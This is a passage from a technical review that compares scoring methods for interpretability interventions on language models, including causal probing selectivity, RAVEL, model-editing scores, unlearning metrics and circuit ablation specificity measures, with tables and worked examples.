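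Selectivity compares the probe's output for an untargeted property before and after the intervention:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m, where m = max(1 − min P_before, max P_before)

The constant m is the largest shift possible from the starting distribution, which equals 1 minus the smallest probability. If the probabilities for "keys" move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is 0.3 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625. With several untargeted properties, selectivity is the average across them.

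Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Canby and colleagues modelled this score on F1. It has the same form as the retention F1, with completeness in place of target damage (T) and selectivity in place of retention. It also has the same weakness, since an intervention that moves every property halfway to its opposite scores 0.5 on completeness, selectivity and the combined score.

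### Counterfactual and removal methods in BERT

In a 2024 experiment, Canby and colleagues tested six interventions on BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. The task was to choose the right verb form in sentences from Wikipedia. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject (singular or plural), and the untargeted property was the number of a noun between the subject and the verb. About 83% of the test sentences had no such noun, so they provided no evidence about selectivity. In the final layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's number with 88.4% accuracy.

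INLP and RLACE are linear removal methods, which delete the directions in the vector that a linear classifier could use to predict the property. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the vector to the other side of their boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are nonlinear counterfactual methods. They train a small neural network as a probe and adjust the vector, within a set limit, until the probe predicts the new value. The table shows final-layer results, with each method at the strength that maximised its reliability.

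| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

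Completeness minus the loss of selectivity, the counterpart of T − C, ranks the methods in the same order as the harmonic mean does. However, PGD (0.12) and INLP (0.11) almost tie on this measure, so the advantage of counterfactual methods over removal is much clearer for AlterRep than for PGD.

The most reliable method also varied by layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12, while the removal methods did worst in nearly every layer. In a summary of the version published in December 2025, Canby and colleagues made the stronger claim that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones.

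Without intervention, BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. More reliable interventions generally had a larger effect on this choice, and AlterRep eliminated nearly all of the accuracy at most strengths. The nonlinear methods could do as much damage, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. At those strengths, completeness was almost perfect, but selectivity had fallen further. Choosing the strength by task damage alone would therefore have favoured a less selective intervention.

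### The same scores for Llama and Pythia

In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied the three scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Their method, HDMI, repeatedly adjusts the final-layer vector to increase the logit of the desired verb form and decrease that of the original one, without needing a probe to find a direction. The results below use the same kind of agreement sentences as the BERT experiment.

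| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-70M | FGSM | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

(The paper gives two conflicting sets of values for PGD on Pythia-70M.)

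HDMI does well on both models, but the middling scores are harder to interpret. In Llama, FGSM achieved 58% of the intended change but also caused 67% of the largest possible change to the untargeted property. Its reliability of 0.42 looks like partial success, but a difference score would be −0.09. In Pythia, FGSM ranks above AlterRep although its completeness is only 0.44. This version of completeness isn't corrected for chance, so a counterfactual intervention that left the probe undecided between singular and plural would score 0.5.

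Khorasani and colleagues also used CausalGym, a collection of grammatical tests. In at least four of its test sets, selectivity was exactly 1 for every method on both models. The untargeted property was the type of the most recent preposition, and many prompts, such as "John walked because", contain no preposition. If every prompt in a set is like this, the probe has only one answer to learn and selectivity can't fall, just as an ablation can't lower the score on a control task that is already at its floor. In the test set for gender, AlterRep's completeness on Pythia was 0.50, but the perfect selectivity raised its reliability to 0.67.

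### What validation probes and task scores miss

A validation probe detects changes only in the property it was trained on. An intervention could preserve the number of every noun and still ruin the model's grammar, and a test of the model's output would reveal that damage. Khorasani and colleagues evaluate HDMI with probes alone, but they give an example from a text-editing variant. They changed "his own bag" to "her own bag" in a sentence about a boy, and the model continued with "She was very upset and felt not want to talk to anyone." Number and gender probes would not detect that error.

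*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a probe can also succeed on activity that has no causal connection to the model's output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a likely case in BAGEL, a model that handles text and images. Across several layers, a probe on the full vector was at least 99.9% accurate, but changing one direction or several in those layers had no spatially selective effect. High completeness on a probe like this would be weak evidence about the model's behaviour.

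Two further problems affect the probes' accuracy. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) finds that probes rely on an irrelevant property whenever it is correlated with the target in their training data, which supports Canby and colleagues' decision to break that correlation. The second problem is specific to concept removal. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the probes' training data contains no vector like the one that removal is supposed to produce. Canby and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could explain the low completeness of INLP and RLACE. If so, part of the gap between removal and counterfactual methods comes from the measurement.

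Task scores have the opposite limitation. If BERT chooses the wrong verb after an intervention, we can't tell from the error whether the intervention changed BERT's representation of the subject's number or damaged something else that the choice depends on. If BERT still chooses correctly, the intervention may have failed, or the model may have recovered the number from another position in the sentence. Probing for both properties before and after the intervention can help separate these explanations. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them.

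### RAVEL's average of cause and isolation

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark to test whether a method can find the part of a vector that represents one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent. They take that part from the model's vector for a sentence about Tokyo, insert it while the model processes a sentence about Paris, and score the model's answers. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French.

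- Cause: the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the other entity's value.
- Isolation: the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer stays correct, averaged over the other attributes.
- Disentangle score: ½ × (cause + isolation)

If collateral damage is 1 − isolation, this average equals ½ + ½(T − C). It ranks methods in the same order as the difference does, but its neutral point is 0.5 instead of 0. Llama2-7B answered about 95% of the benchmark's prompts correctly, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 0.48. For entities not seen in training, a sparse autoencoder (an algorithm that extracts learned features) scored 0.486 and principal component analysis scored 0.395, so neither was clearly better than leaving the model alone.

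MDAS performed best overall, with a score of 0.601. It learns a set of directions by training on both objectives, whereas the related method DAS trains only on cause. However, MDAS failed to generalise to new entities on verbs, whose attributes include past tense and pronunciation. The table adds the harmonic mean of the two average scores.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Average | Harmonic mean |
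|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 52.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| MDAS | 8.8 | 90.2 | 49.5 | 16.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 44.0 | 52.1 | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| Principal component analysis | 78.6 | 4.0 | 41.3 | 7.6 |

MDAS changes the target attribute on only 8.8% of the prompts, but the average places it close to DAS, which changes it on more than half. The harmonic mean makes MDAS's failure obvious. *SAEBench* (2025) uses the same average to compare sparse autoencoders, so its scores near 0.5 need the same caution.

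### Three scores for edited facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, a method that inserts a fact by changing the weights of one MLP block, and CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts for testing such edits. For example, an edit might make the model say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Three scores measure the result:

- Efficacy (ES): how often the model prefers the new answer to the old one on the original prompt.
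- Paraphrase (PS): how often it does so when the prompt is reworded.
- Neighbourhood (NS): how often it still prefers the true answer for similar subjects, such as other physicists.

The overall score is their harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

The results for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, show why this matters. Fine-tuning here means ordinary further training on the new fact, while MEND uses a second network to calculate the weight changes. The ordinary average is added for comparison.

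| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 39.3 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 69.0 | 25.5 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 68.3 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 92.6 | 91.5 |

Fine-tuning makes the model give the new answer for almost every similar subject. It still scores slightly higher than MEND on the ordinary average, but barely higher than the unedited model on the harmonic mean.

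Two of the three scores measure the intended change, however, so side effects count for less than they would in a two-way mean. If the efficacy and paraphrase scores are perfect and the neighbourhood score is 0.5, the harmonic mean is 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.5. The neighbourhood score also isn't corrected for the baseline. The unedited model scored 83.0 and ROME scored 78.9, so the edit accounts for only 4.1 points of ROME's 21.1-point shortfall from 100.

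The choice of controls matters as much in model editing as in ablation. An older test, zsRE, measures specificity with an unrelated fact. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on it before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with any of seven methods. CounterFact measures specificity with similar subjects, and fine-tuning the same model reduced its neighbourhood score from 78.1 to 40.4. The zsRE scores showed almost none of this damage. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes CounterFact's test harder by putting the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt.

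*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) combines the three scores with the same harmonic mean, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) still uses them to evaluate long series of edits.

### Forgetting and retaining

Unlearning papers divide the test data into a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. The ideal result is usually a model retrained from scratch without the forget data. This gives unlearning a reference that ablation lacks. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures progress towards it as

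progress = |unlearned − original| / |retrained − original|

where each term is a model's score on the forget set and the result is capped at 1. If the original model scores 0.9 and the retrained one 0.4, an unlearned model with 0.5 has made 80% of the progress. The absolute value in the numerator is a flaw, because a model that moved the wrong way, to 1.0, would be credited with 20%. The paper combines several such measures in a harmonic mean, then takes another harmonic mean of forgetting and retained utility.

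This nesting is common. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) follows OpenUnlearning, a widely used evaluation suite, and reports

overall score = HM(memorisation score, utility score)

where HM is the harmonic mean and a higher memorisation score means that less of the forget set remains. Utility is itself the harmonic mean of fluency and a model utility score, which is in turn the harmonic mean of nine metrics. One very poor result can therefore pull down the whole score. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) gives this as the reason for using harmonic means. It also makes the final number hard to interpret without its components.

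*AI Engram* (2026) describes an older score, forget quality, which is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models. A high value means the test found no clear difference. Forget quality is a poor measure of the size of the remaining gap, because the same gap generally gives a lower p-value when the test has more questions.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) multiplies forgetting by retained utility after correcting utility for chance. In ablation terms, the product is T(1 − C). Total destruction scores 0, uniform half damage scores 0.25, and clean half removal scores 0.50. The retention F1 gives the last two 0.50 and 0.67, so the product separates them more widely, but it still scores uniform half damage above a clean removal of 20%.

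All of these scores can miss knowledge that remains inside the model. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) gives the example of logit masking, which prevents an image classifier from choosing the forgotten class but changes none of its weights. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, masking reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 82.5% to 0, while accuracy on the other classes rose from 89.6% to 90.9%. Judged only by its outputs, the masked network was as good as a retrained one, which scored 0 and 90.7%.

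They therefore define selectivity separately for each layer:

selectivity = (AUC_before − AUC_after) − (ACC_before − ACC_after)

AUC measures how well a linear probe at that layer separates the forgotten class from the others. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. ACC is the classification accuracy among the retained classes at the same layer. Logit masking does not change any hidden layer, so both differences are zero, as is its selectivity. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) similarly tests both a network's output and linear probes on its internal features.

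The layer-wise score has the form T − C, but T and C have different ranges. If an intervention scrambles a layer so that both measures fall to chance, with AUC dropping from 1.0 to 0.5 and accuracy on nine retained classes from 0.90 to 0.11, the score is 0.50 − 0.79 = −0.29. Dividing each drop by the distance between its starting value and chance would give 1 − 1 = 0. Hatami and colleagues compare each method with a retrained network, which is sensible because a network that has never seen the forgotten class may still separate its images from others by general features such as colour.

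### Why the combinations differ

The harmonic mean suits fields where an easy but useless solution gets a perfect score on one measure, such as doing nothing in causal probing or giving the new answer to every prompt in fact editing. Editing and unlearning also combine more than two scores, and a harmonic mean can include any number of them without classifying each as a benefit or a harm.

RAVEL's average seems to reflect a different aim. Huang and colleagues expect that some attributes, such as latitude and longitude, may be impossible to separate in a given model, and they treat such a failure as evidence of how the model organises knowledge. Their training objective for MDAS also adds the two goals, so the average resembles what the method optimises. Hatami and colleagues compare each layer with its own state before the intervention, so a difference is the natural choice. A difference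 can also be negative, which means that the method damaged the retained classes more than the forgotten one.

These formulas don't transfer directly to ablation, because most of them start from success rates that already run from 0 to 1. In model editing, researchers know which new answer should appear and can count how often it does. Ablation produces only a loss of performance, so its score, unlike an efficacy score, depends on the choice of denominator. The closest parallel in causal probing is concept removal, which defines complete success as a probe with no preference. As with ablation, the definition of complete success is the most debatable part of the score.

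## Why scores based on the target drop alone mislead

Many searches for important components measure only target damage (T). The argument against judging them this way has three steps:

1. Researchers judge a search method by how far its masks lower performance on the target task.
2. The largest drops often come from components that every task needs.
3. Methods that find such components therefore get the best scores, even if nothing they find is specific to the target.

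Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report in *Slaying the Hydra* that altering only the output of the first MLP block in GPT-2 small removed the model's ability to do every task they tested. A search judged by T could rank that block first for any task and get a nearly perfect score, so they left MLP blocks out of their comparison. The universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B pose the same problem for searches over attention heads.

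A defender of such a search can reply that shared components may be part of how the model does the task. A model must read two numbers before adding them, so the components that read them contribute to addition even if translation also uses those components. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour reusable operations, such as retrieving an item from the text, and that reuse may help models cope with new situations.

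The reply supports the claim that the task depends on these components, which makes them worth studying in their own right. It does not show that they distinguish this task from others, or justify removing them to eliminate a single ability. It also doesn't explain why two tasks share components. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, whose work Li and Subramani discuss, found that two language tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads, and concluded that the tasks share an algorithm. But the overlap would be the same if every task needed those heads. Telling the two explanations apart requires a comparison with unrelated tasks.

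### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani made that comparison with six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with the right name
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt
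- answering school science questions from the easy and challenge sets of the ARC benchmark, which count as two tasks

Li and Subramani used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. For every task, they paired 1,000 prompts with altered versions that have different answers. They estimated each component's effect from the change in its output and the answer's sensitivity to that output, much as Han and colleagues did. Their two selection methods, EAP-IG and RelP, calculate this sensitivity differently. Each prompt's circuit consisted of the top 10% of components, and the task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits.

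They then zeroed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Two scores summarise the results:

necessity = (accuracy under a random mask − accuracy under the circuit mask) / unmasked accuracy

specificity gap = drop under the task's own circuit − average drop under the other five circuits

The random mask has the same size and make-up as the circuit but is drawn from the rest of the network. If accuracy is 90% without a mask, 70% under the random mask and 25% under the circuit mask, necessity is (70 − 25) / 90 = 0.50. The table shows averages over all models and tasks.

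| Circuits made of | Selection method | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The circuits with the highest necessity have the smallest specificity gap, so a researcher who chose among these four options by necessity would pick the one whose circuits are almost interchangeable between tasks. The random mask controls for the damage that any mask of that size would do, but it does not prevent this mistake, because it is drawn from outside the circuit and so never contains the circuit's shared components.

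The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gaps were 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, the gap was between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Replacing components with their averages instead of zeros gave the same overall pattern, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

### Why the circuits overlap

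Li and Subramani attribute the small gaps to overlap between circuits. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Under EAP-IG, the index for two different tasks averaged 0.56 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks. In the Gemma models, the index ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for logic and IOI were identical, so masking one had the same effect as masking the other. Neuron circuits had an index of at most 0.19, except for the two sets of ARC questions, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56.

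They also divided each pair of circuits into the part the two tasks share and the parts that only one has, using only components that appeared in the circuit for every prompt. Ablating the shared part caused the largest drop on every task except addition, which directly supports the second step of the argument. Ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit generally harmed the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. But ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so circuits of heads and MLP blocks can sometimes isolate a task.

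In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads directed 76% of its attention to the start-of-text token, which carries no information about the task. Another directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in IOI sentences. This second head seems to pick out the important words whatever the task is, which is consistent with the argument that shared components can contribute to the task.

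### Specific circuits that miss most of the computation

Neuron circuits are only partly specific to their tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of accuracy on the colour task and the two ARC sets. Ablating another task's neurons still removed 26% to 31% of accuracy on these four tasks.

IOI did not fit the pattern, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated the experiment with learned features in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top 10% of features for each individual prompt lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.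 The target score can therefore stay the same after an ablation because averaging over prompts left out the components the task depends on.

Neuron circuits can be specific to a task and still leave out nearly all the neurons that a given answer depends on. Under EAP-IG, a task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the heads and MLP blocks selected for a single prompt, but only 3.9% of the neurons. The figures for RelP were 78.4% and 4.5%. Learned features did not clearly resolve this trade-off between specificity and consistency across prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, their specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy, close to the 29.7% for neurons, with about a tenth as many units, but they were only slightly more consistent between prompts.

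### Mask size as a hidden advantage

A search can also produce a large target drop by masking more of the network. Li and Subramani give an example from OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 heads and MLP blocks. Near the end of training, the model's accuracy on the colour task was between 93% and 98%. Masking a circuit built from the top 30% of components reduced it to about 29%, while a random mask of the same size reduced it to between 38% and 63%. When the circuit was built from the top 10%, a random mask did as much damage as masking the circuit.

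Masks built with the same percentage can differ greatly in size. In Gemma-2-2B, the EAP-IG addition circuit made of heads and MLP blocks contained about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Zeroing these blocks removes roughly 221,000 neurons, 92% of the total, which probably no task could survive. (It also leaves too few MLP blocks for a random mask of the same make-up, so the necessity score for this circuit is probably unreliable.) The neuron circuit for addition contained only about 850 neurons, yet zeroing it still removed all accuracy on the task. Comparing coarse with fine components therefore partly means comparing very large masks with small ones.

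The specificity gap also shrank for neuron circuits as the masks grew. When Li and Subramani built the circuits from the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 points under RelP. The larger masks in the 46-task study by Han and colleagues also had lower damage shares.

Neuron circuits also vary in size between tasks, and the specificity gap does not correct for this. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for the ARC challenge set had about 170 neurons, while the other five circuits averaged about 2,600. Ablating it still harmed ARC performance more than ablating the others did on average, so size cannot explain the result. The colour task's circuit had about 6,900 neurons, while the others averaged about 1,200, so part of its gap could come from size.

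In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), cutting every edge (a connection between components) in the circuit for IOI reduced median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. The number of edges cut clearly doesn't explain the drop. But the comparison has no control task, so the circuit could still consist of connections that many tasks use.

Researchers can address the problem of size by ranking the components once, masking the top one, then the top two, and so on, and plotting the damage as a curve. This prevents them from reporting only a size that makes the result look good. However, the curve must also include collateral damage (C), as this invented example shows.

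| Heads masked | Search X: T | Search X: C | Search Y: T | Search Y: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Search X does more target damage at every size, so it would look clearly better than Y if we plotted T alone. But T − C never exceeds 0.10 for X, while it reaches 0.55 for Y.

### Kill, net and the circuit recognition score

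Vaidyanathan and colleagues drew such curves for attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated word sequence, and tracking which object is in which box. They masked a head by replacing its output with its output on an altered prompt, and measured performance by the average logit difference.

Their score for target damage, called kill, uses the full-ablation denominator:

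kill = (unmasked score − masked score) / (unmasked score − score with every candidate head masked)

Net subtracts the damage to the other tasks, each measured against its own reference:

net = min(1, kill on the target) − average of max(0, kill on each control)

Net caps kill on the target at 1 and floors kill on each control at 0, so target damage beyond full ablation and gains on the controls do not count. Suppose kill is 1.2 on the target and 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.6 on four controls. The controls average zero, so a plain difference would be 1.2, higher than a perfectly selective mask should score. Net is 1 − 0.6/4 = 0.85. However, the formula does not cap the controls at 1, so a kill of 3 on one of the four would lower net by 0.75. Capping the controls as well would limit that reduction to 0.25.

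The circuit recognition score (CRS) reduces a whole curve to one number:

CRS = Σ w × min(1, value at that size) / Σ w

The weight w for each size is its spacing from the neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small masks count for more. On a curve from 1 to 25 heads, the first five sizes have more than half the total weight, compared with a fifth in an ordinary average. In the invented searches above, X has a higher CRS than Y for kill (0.77 against 0.50) but a lower one for net (0.08 against 0.39).

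The table gives the CRS for seven ways of ranking heads, averaged over the 15 combinations of model and task. The last column shows the lowest of the 15 results. "Signed" rankings put the heads that most help the right answer first, while "unsigned" rankings order heads by the size of their effect in either direction.

| Ranking method | Kill (mean) | Net (mean) | Net (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
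| JuntaLearner, default settings | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Patching each head separately, signed | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| EAP-IG, unsigned | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| EAP, unsigned | 0.39 | 0.31 | −0.11 |

Signed EAP and MAttr are nearly tied on kill, but their worst net scores are 0.25 apart. A negative net score means that, averaged over mask sizes, ablating the heads chosen for a task harmed the other tasks more than the target. Unsigned EAP has the lowest kill score in the table, yet its average net score is higher than either version of EAP-IG's.

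The clearest example is Qwen3-1.7B, where signed EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of the five tasks but had a negative net score on three. Its highest-ranked heads for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.12 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each head separately.

The first two rows complicate the argument against target-only searches, because both methods considered only the target task and still have the highest net scores in the table. One is JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose. It tests heads in groups, which helps it handle self-repair (other heads taking over from a masked one), and in this comparison it chose groups only by how much they affected the target task. The other method patches heads one at a time. A target-only search therefore does not always select shared components, at least when it can choose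 only attention heads, but we can't tell from the kill score whether a particular search has done so.

### Overshoot and the choice between CPR and CMD

Researchers also run the opposite experiment, in which they keep a circuit and ablate everything else. Faithfulness is the share of performance that survives:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (unmasked score − score with everything ablated)

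A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Some components make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the whole model, which is called overshoot.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, propose two summaries of faithfulness over circuit size. They wanted to compare search methods without letting the result depend on where a researcher cuts off the ranking. They measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network, and calculate:

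- CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio), the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better.
- CMD (integrated circuit–model distance), the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better.

CPR and CMD can rank methods differently because overshoot raises both, and a higher CPR is better while a higher CMD is worse. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.4 at every size below the full network, and another's have 0.9. The first method has the better CPR (1.30 against 0.92), but the second has the better CMD (0.07 against 0.30). Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for researchers who want to find the components that help with the task, and CMD for those who want to explain everything the model does on it, including the components that hurt performance.

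Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr and JuntaLearner on 12 combinations of model and task from MIB. They found that MAttr had a higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. JuntaLearner did much better on 1 − CMD, with a total of 9.1 out of a possible 12, compared with 1.0 for MAttr. Each method also tended to do best on the test closest to its training. MAttr is trained by ablating everything outside the circuit, as in the faithfulness test, while JuntaLearner is trained by ablating the circuit itself, as in the kill test.

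CPR and CMD have a different weakness. They give equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so circuits containing between half and all of the network account for half of the area, although nearly any ranking does well at those sizes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two faithfulness curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. In one, performance recovers from the smallest circuits onwards, while in the other it stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the network and then overshoots.

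| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The early curve is better evidence for a claim that a few components account for most of the performance on the target task, and only CRS ranks that curve first. But all three faithfulness summaries use only the target task, so a circuit made of components that every task needs could score well on any of them. They therefore cannot replace a measure of collateral damage.

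### Filtering for selectivity

If target damage alone can lead a search to shared components, one solution is to include control tasks in the search. The simplest way is to discard components that fail a selectivity test. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, looked for heads that copy a website's domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. They ablated heads one at a time in five models and calculated

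selectivity = drop on the target − average drop on three controls

where each drop is the loss in the right answer's log-probability. Two controls kept the record but asked for the website's category or the meaning of "IP", and the third was simple arithmetic without a record. Kadir and colleagues kept only heads with positive selectivity. From these, they took the 20 with the strongest effects when they moved the heads' outputs between prompts.

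A threshold of zero is lenient. A head passes even if masking it reduces target performance by 1.00 nats and control performance by 0.95 nats, and after that selectivity does not affect its ranking. The filter also tests heads one at a time, so it does not guarantee that the 20 heads are selective when masked together.

Kadir and colleagues then trained a classifier on the 20 heads' outputs to detect when a model was retrieving network information. It separated retrieval prompts from the controls perfectly or almost perfectly in all five models. But it also flagged every prompt that asked for an IP address without providing a record, so it was responding to the wording of the question. A further filter removed heads whose activity also reacted to network vocabulary, leaving one to nine per model. The false alarm rate then fell from 100% to 0% in the three Qwen models but stayed at 100% in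 the two Gemma models, while the classifier separated the original prompts as well as before. Although this experiment tested what can be detected from the heads' activity rather than what removing them damages, it shows that a set of heads can pass every control in a filter and still fail one that the filter left out.

### Training masks to be selective

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, made specificity part of the search objective itself. They asked whether a model uses different components to answer different kinds of question about the same fact, such as an open question about the capital of France and a true-or-false statement about it. For each combination of fact and question type, they trained a mask over attention heads and MLP neurons to minimise

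loss = necessity loss + sufficiency loss + specificity loss + 10 × sparsity loss

- The necessity loss is low when zeroing the masked components reduces the probability of the right answer to chance.
- The sufficiency loss is low when restoring only those components' activity recovers the answer after the experimenters have hidden the subject, here "France".
- The specificity loss is low when neither intervention changes the results for other facts or other question types.
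- The sparsity loss is low when the mask is small.

Elhelo and colleagues evaluated the masks on rewordings and other facts that they had not used in training. For facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, the masks reduced accuracy on their targets by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other question types, and on other facts in the same question type, fell by at most 8%. In Gemma-2-27B, accuracy on these controls changed by at most 2%, but accuracy on some targets fell by only 10%. Elhelo and colleagues note that the specificity loss, which protects the controls, can prevent a mask from fully suppressing its target.

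Their entanglement score combines the two kinds of damage, with 0 as the ideal:

entanglement = ⅓ × [(1 − T) + C for other facts + C for other question types]

All three terms correct for chance and are capped at 1. If both kinds of collateral damage equal C and target damage is T, the score is (1 − T + 2C) / 3, where lower is better. It therefore ranks masks by T − 2C, counting collateral damage twice as heavily as target damage. Total destruction scores 0.67 and a mask with no effect scores 0.33. Open questions averaged 0.12 and true-or-false statements 0.25. A mask that removed only a quarter of the target ability and harmed nothing else would also score 0.25, so the evidence for separate components is much weaker for true-or-false statements.

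The masks were also less selective outside their training conditions, in which the models answered directly. For each type of question about landmarks and their countries, Elhelo and colleagues applied to Gemma-2-9B whichever other type's mask did the most harm. Accuracy fell by at most 8% when the model answered directly, but by 11% to 31% when it reasoned step by step first. They interpret this as evidence that reasoning draws on several stored versions of the same fact. If so, the masks spared the way the model answers directly but damaged other ways it can reach the same answer.

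## Random masks, matched controls and uncertainty

A selectivity score above zero is weak evidence by itself, because many random masks also score above zero. Unrelated components usually harm one task slightly more than another, and a limited number of test questions adds noise. Researchers therefore need the score's null distribution, the values it takes for masks with no special relation to the target task. In Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, the score was the loss on a copying task minus the loss on addition. Random sets of five heads averaged 0.011 nats, but the middle 90% ranged from −0.130 to 0.163, so a score of 0.15 would be unremarkable.

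Testing many components and choosing those with the highest damage estimates makes it even easier to mistake noise for a real effect. Suppose that none of 144 heads affects a task and that each damage estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.13 on average, and the top five will average about 0.11.

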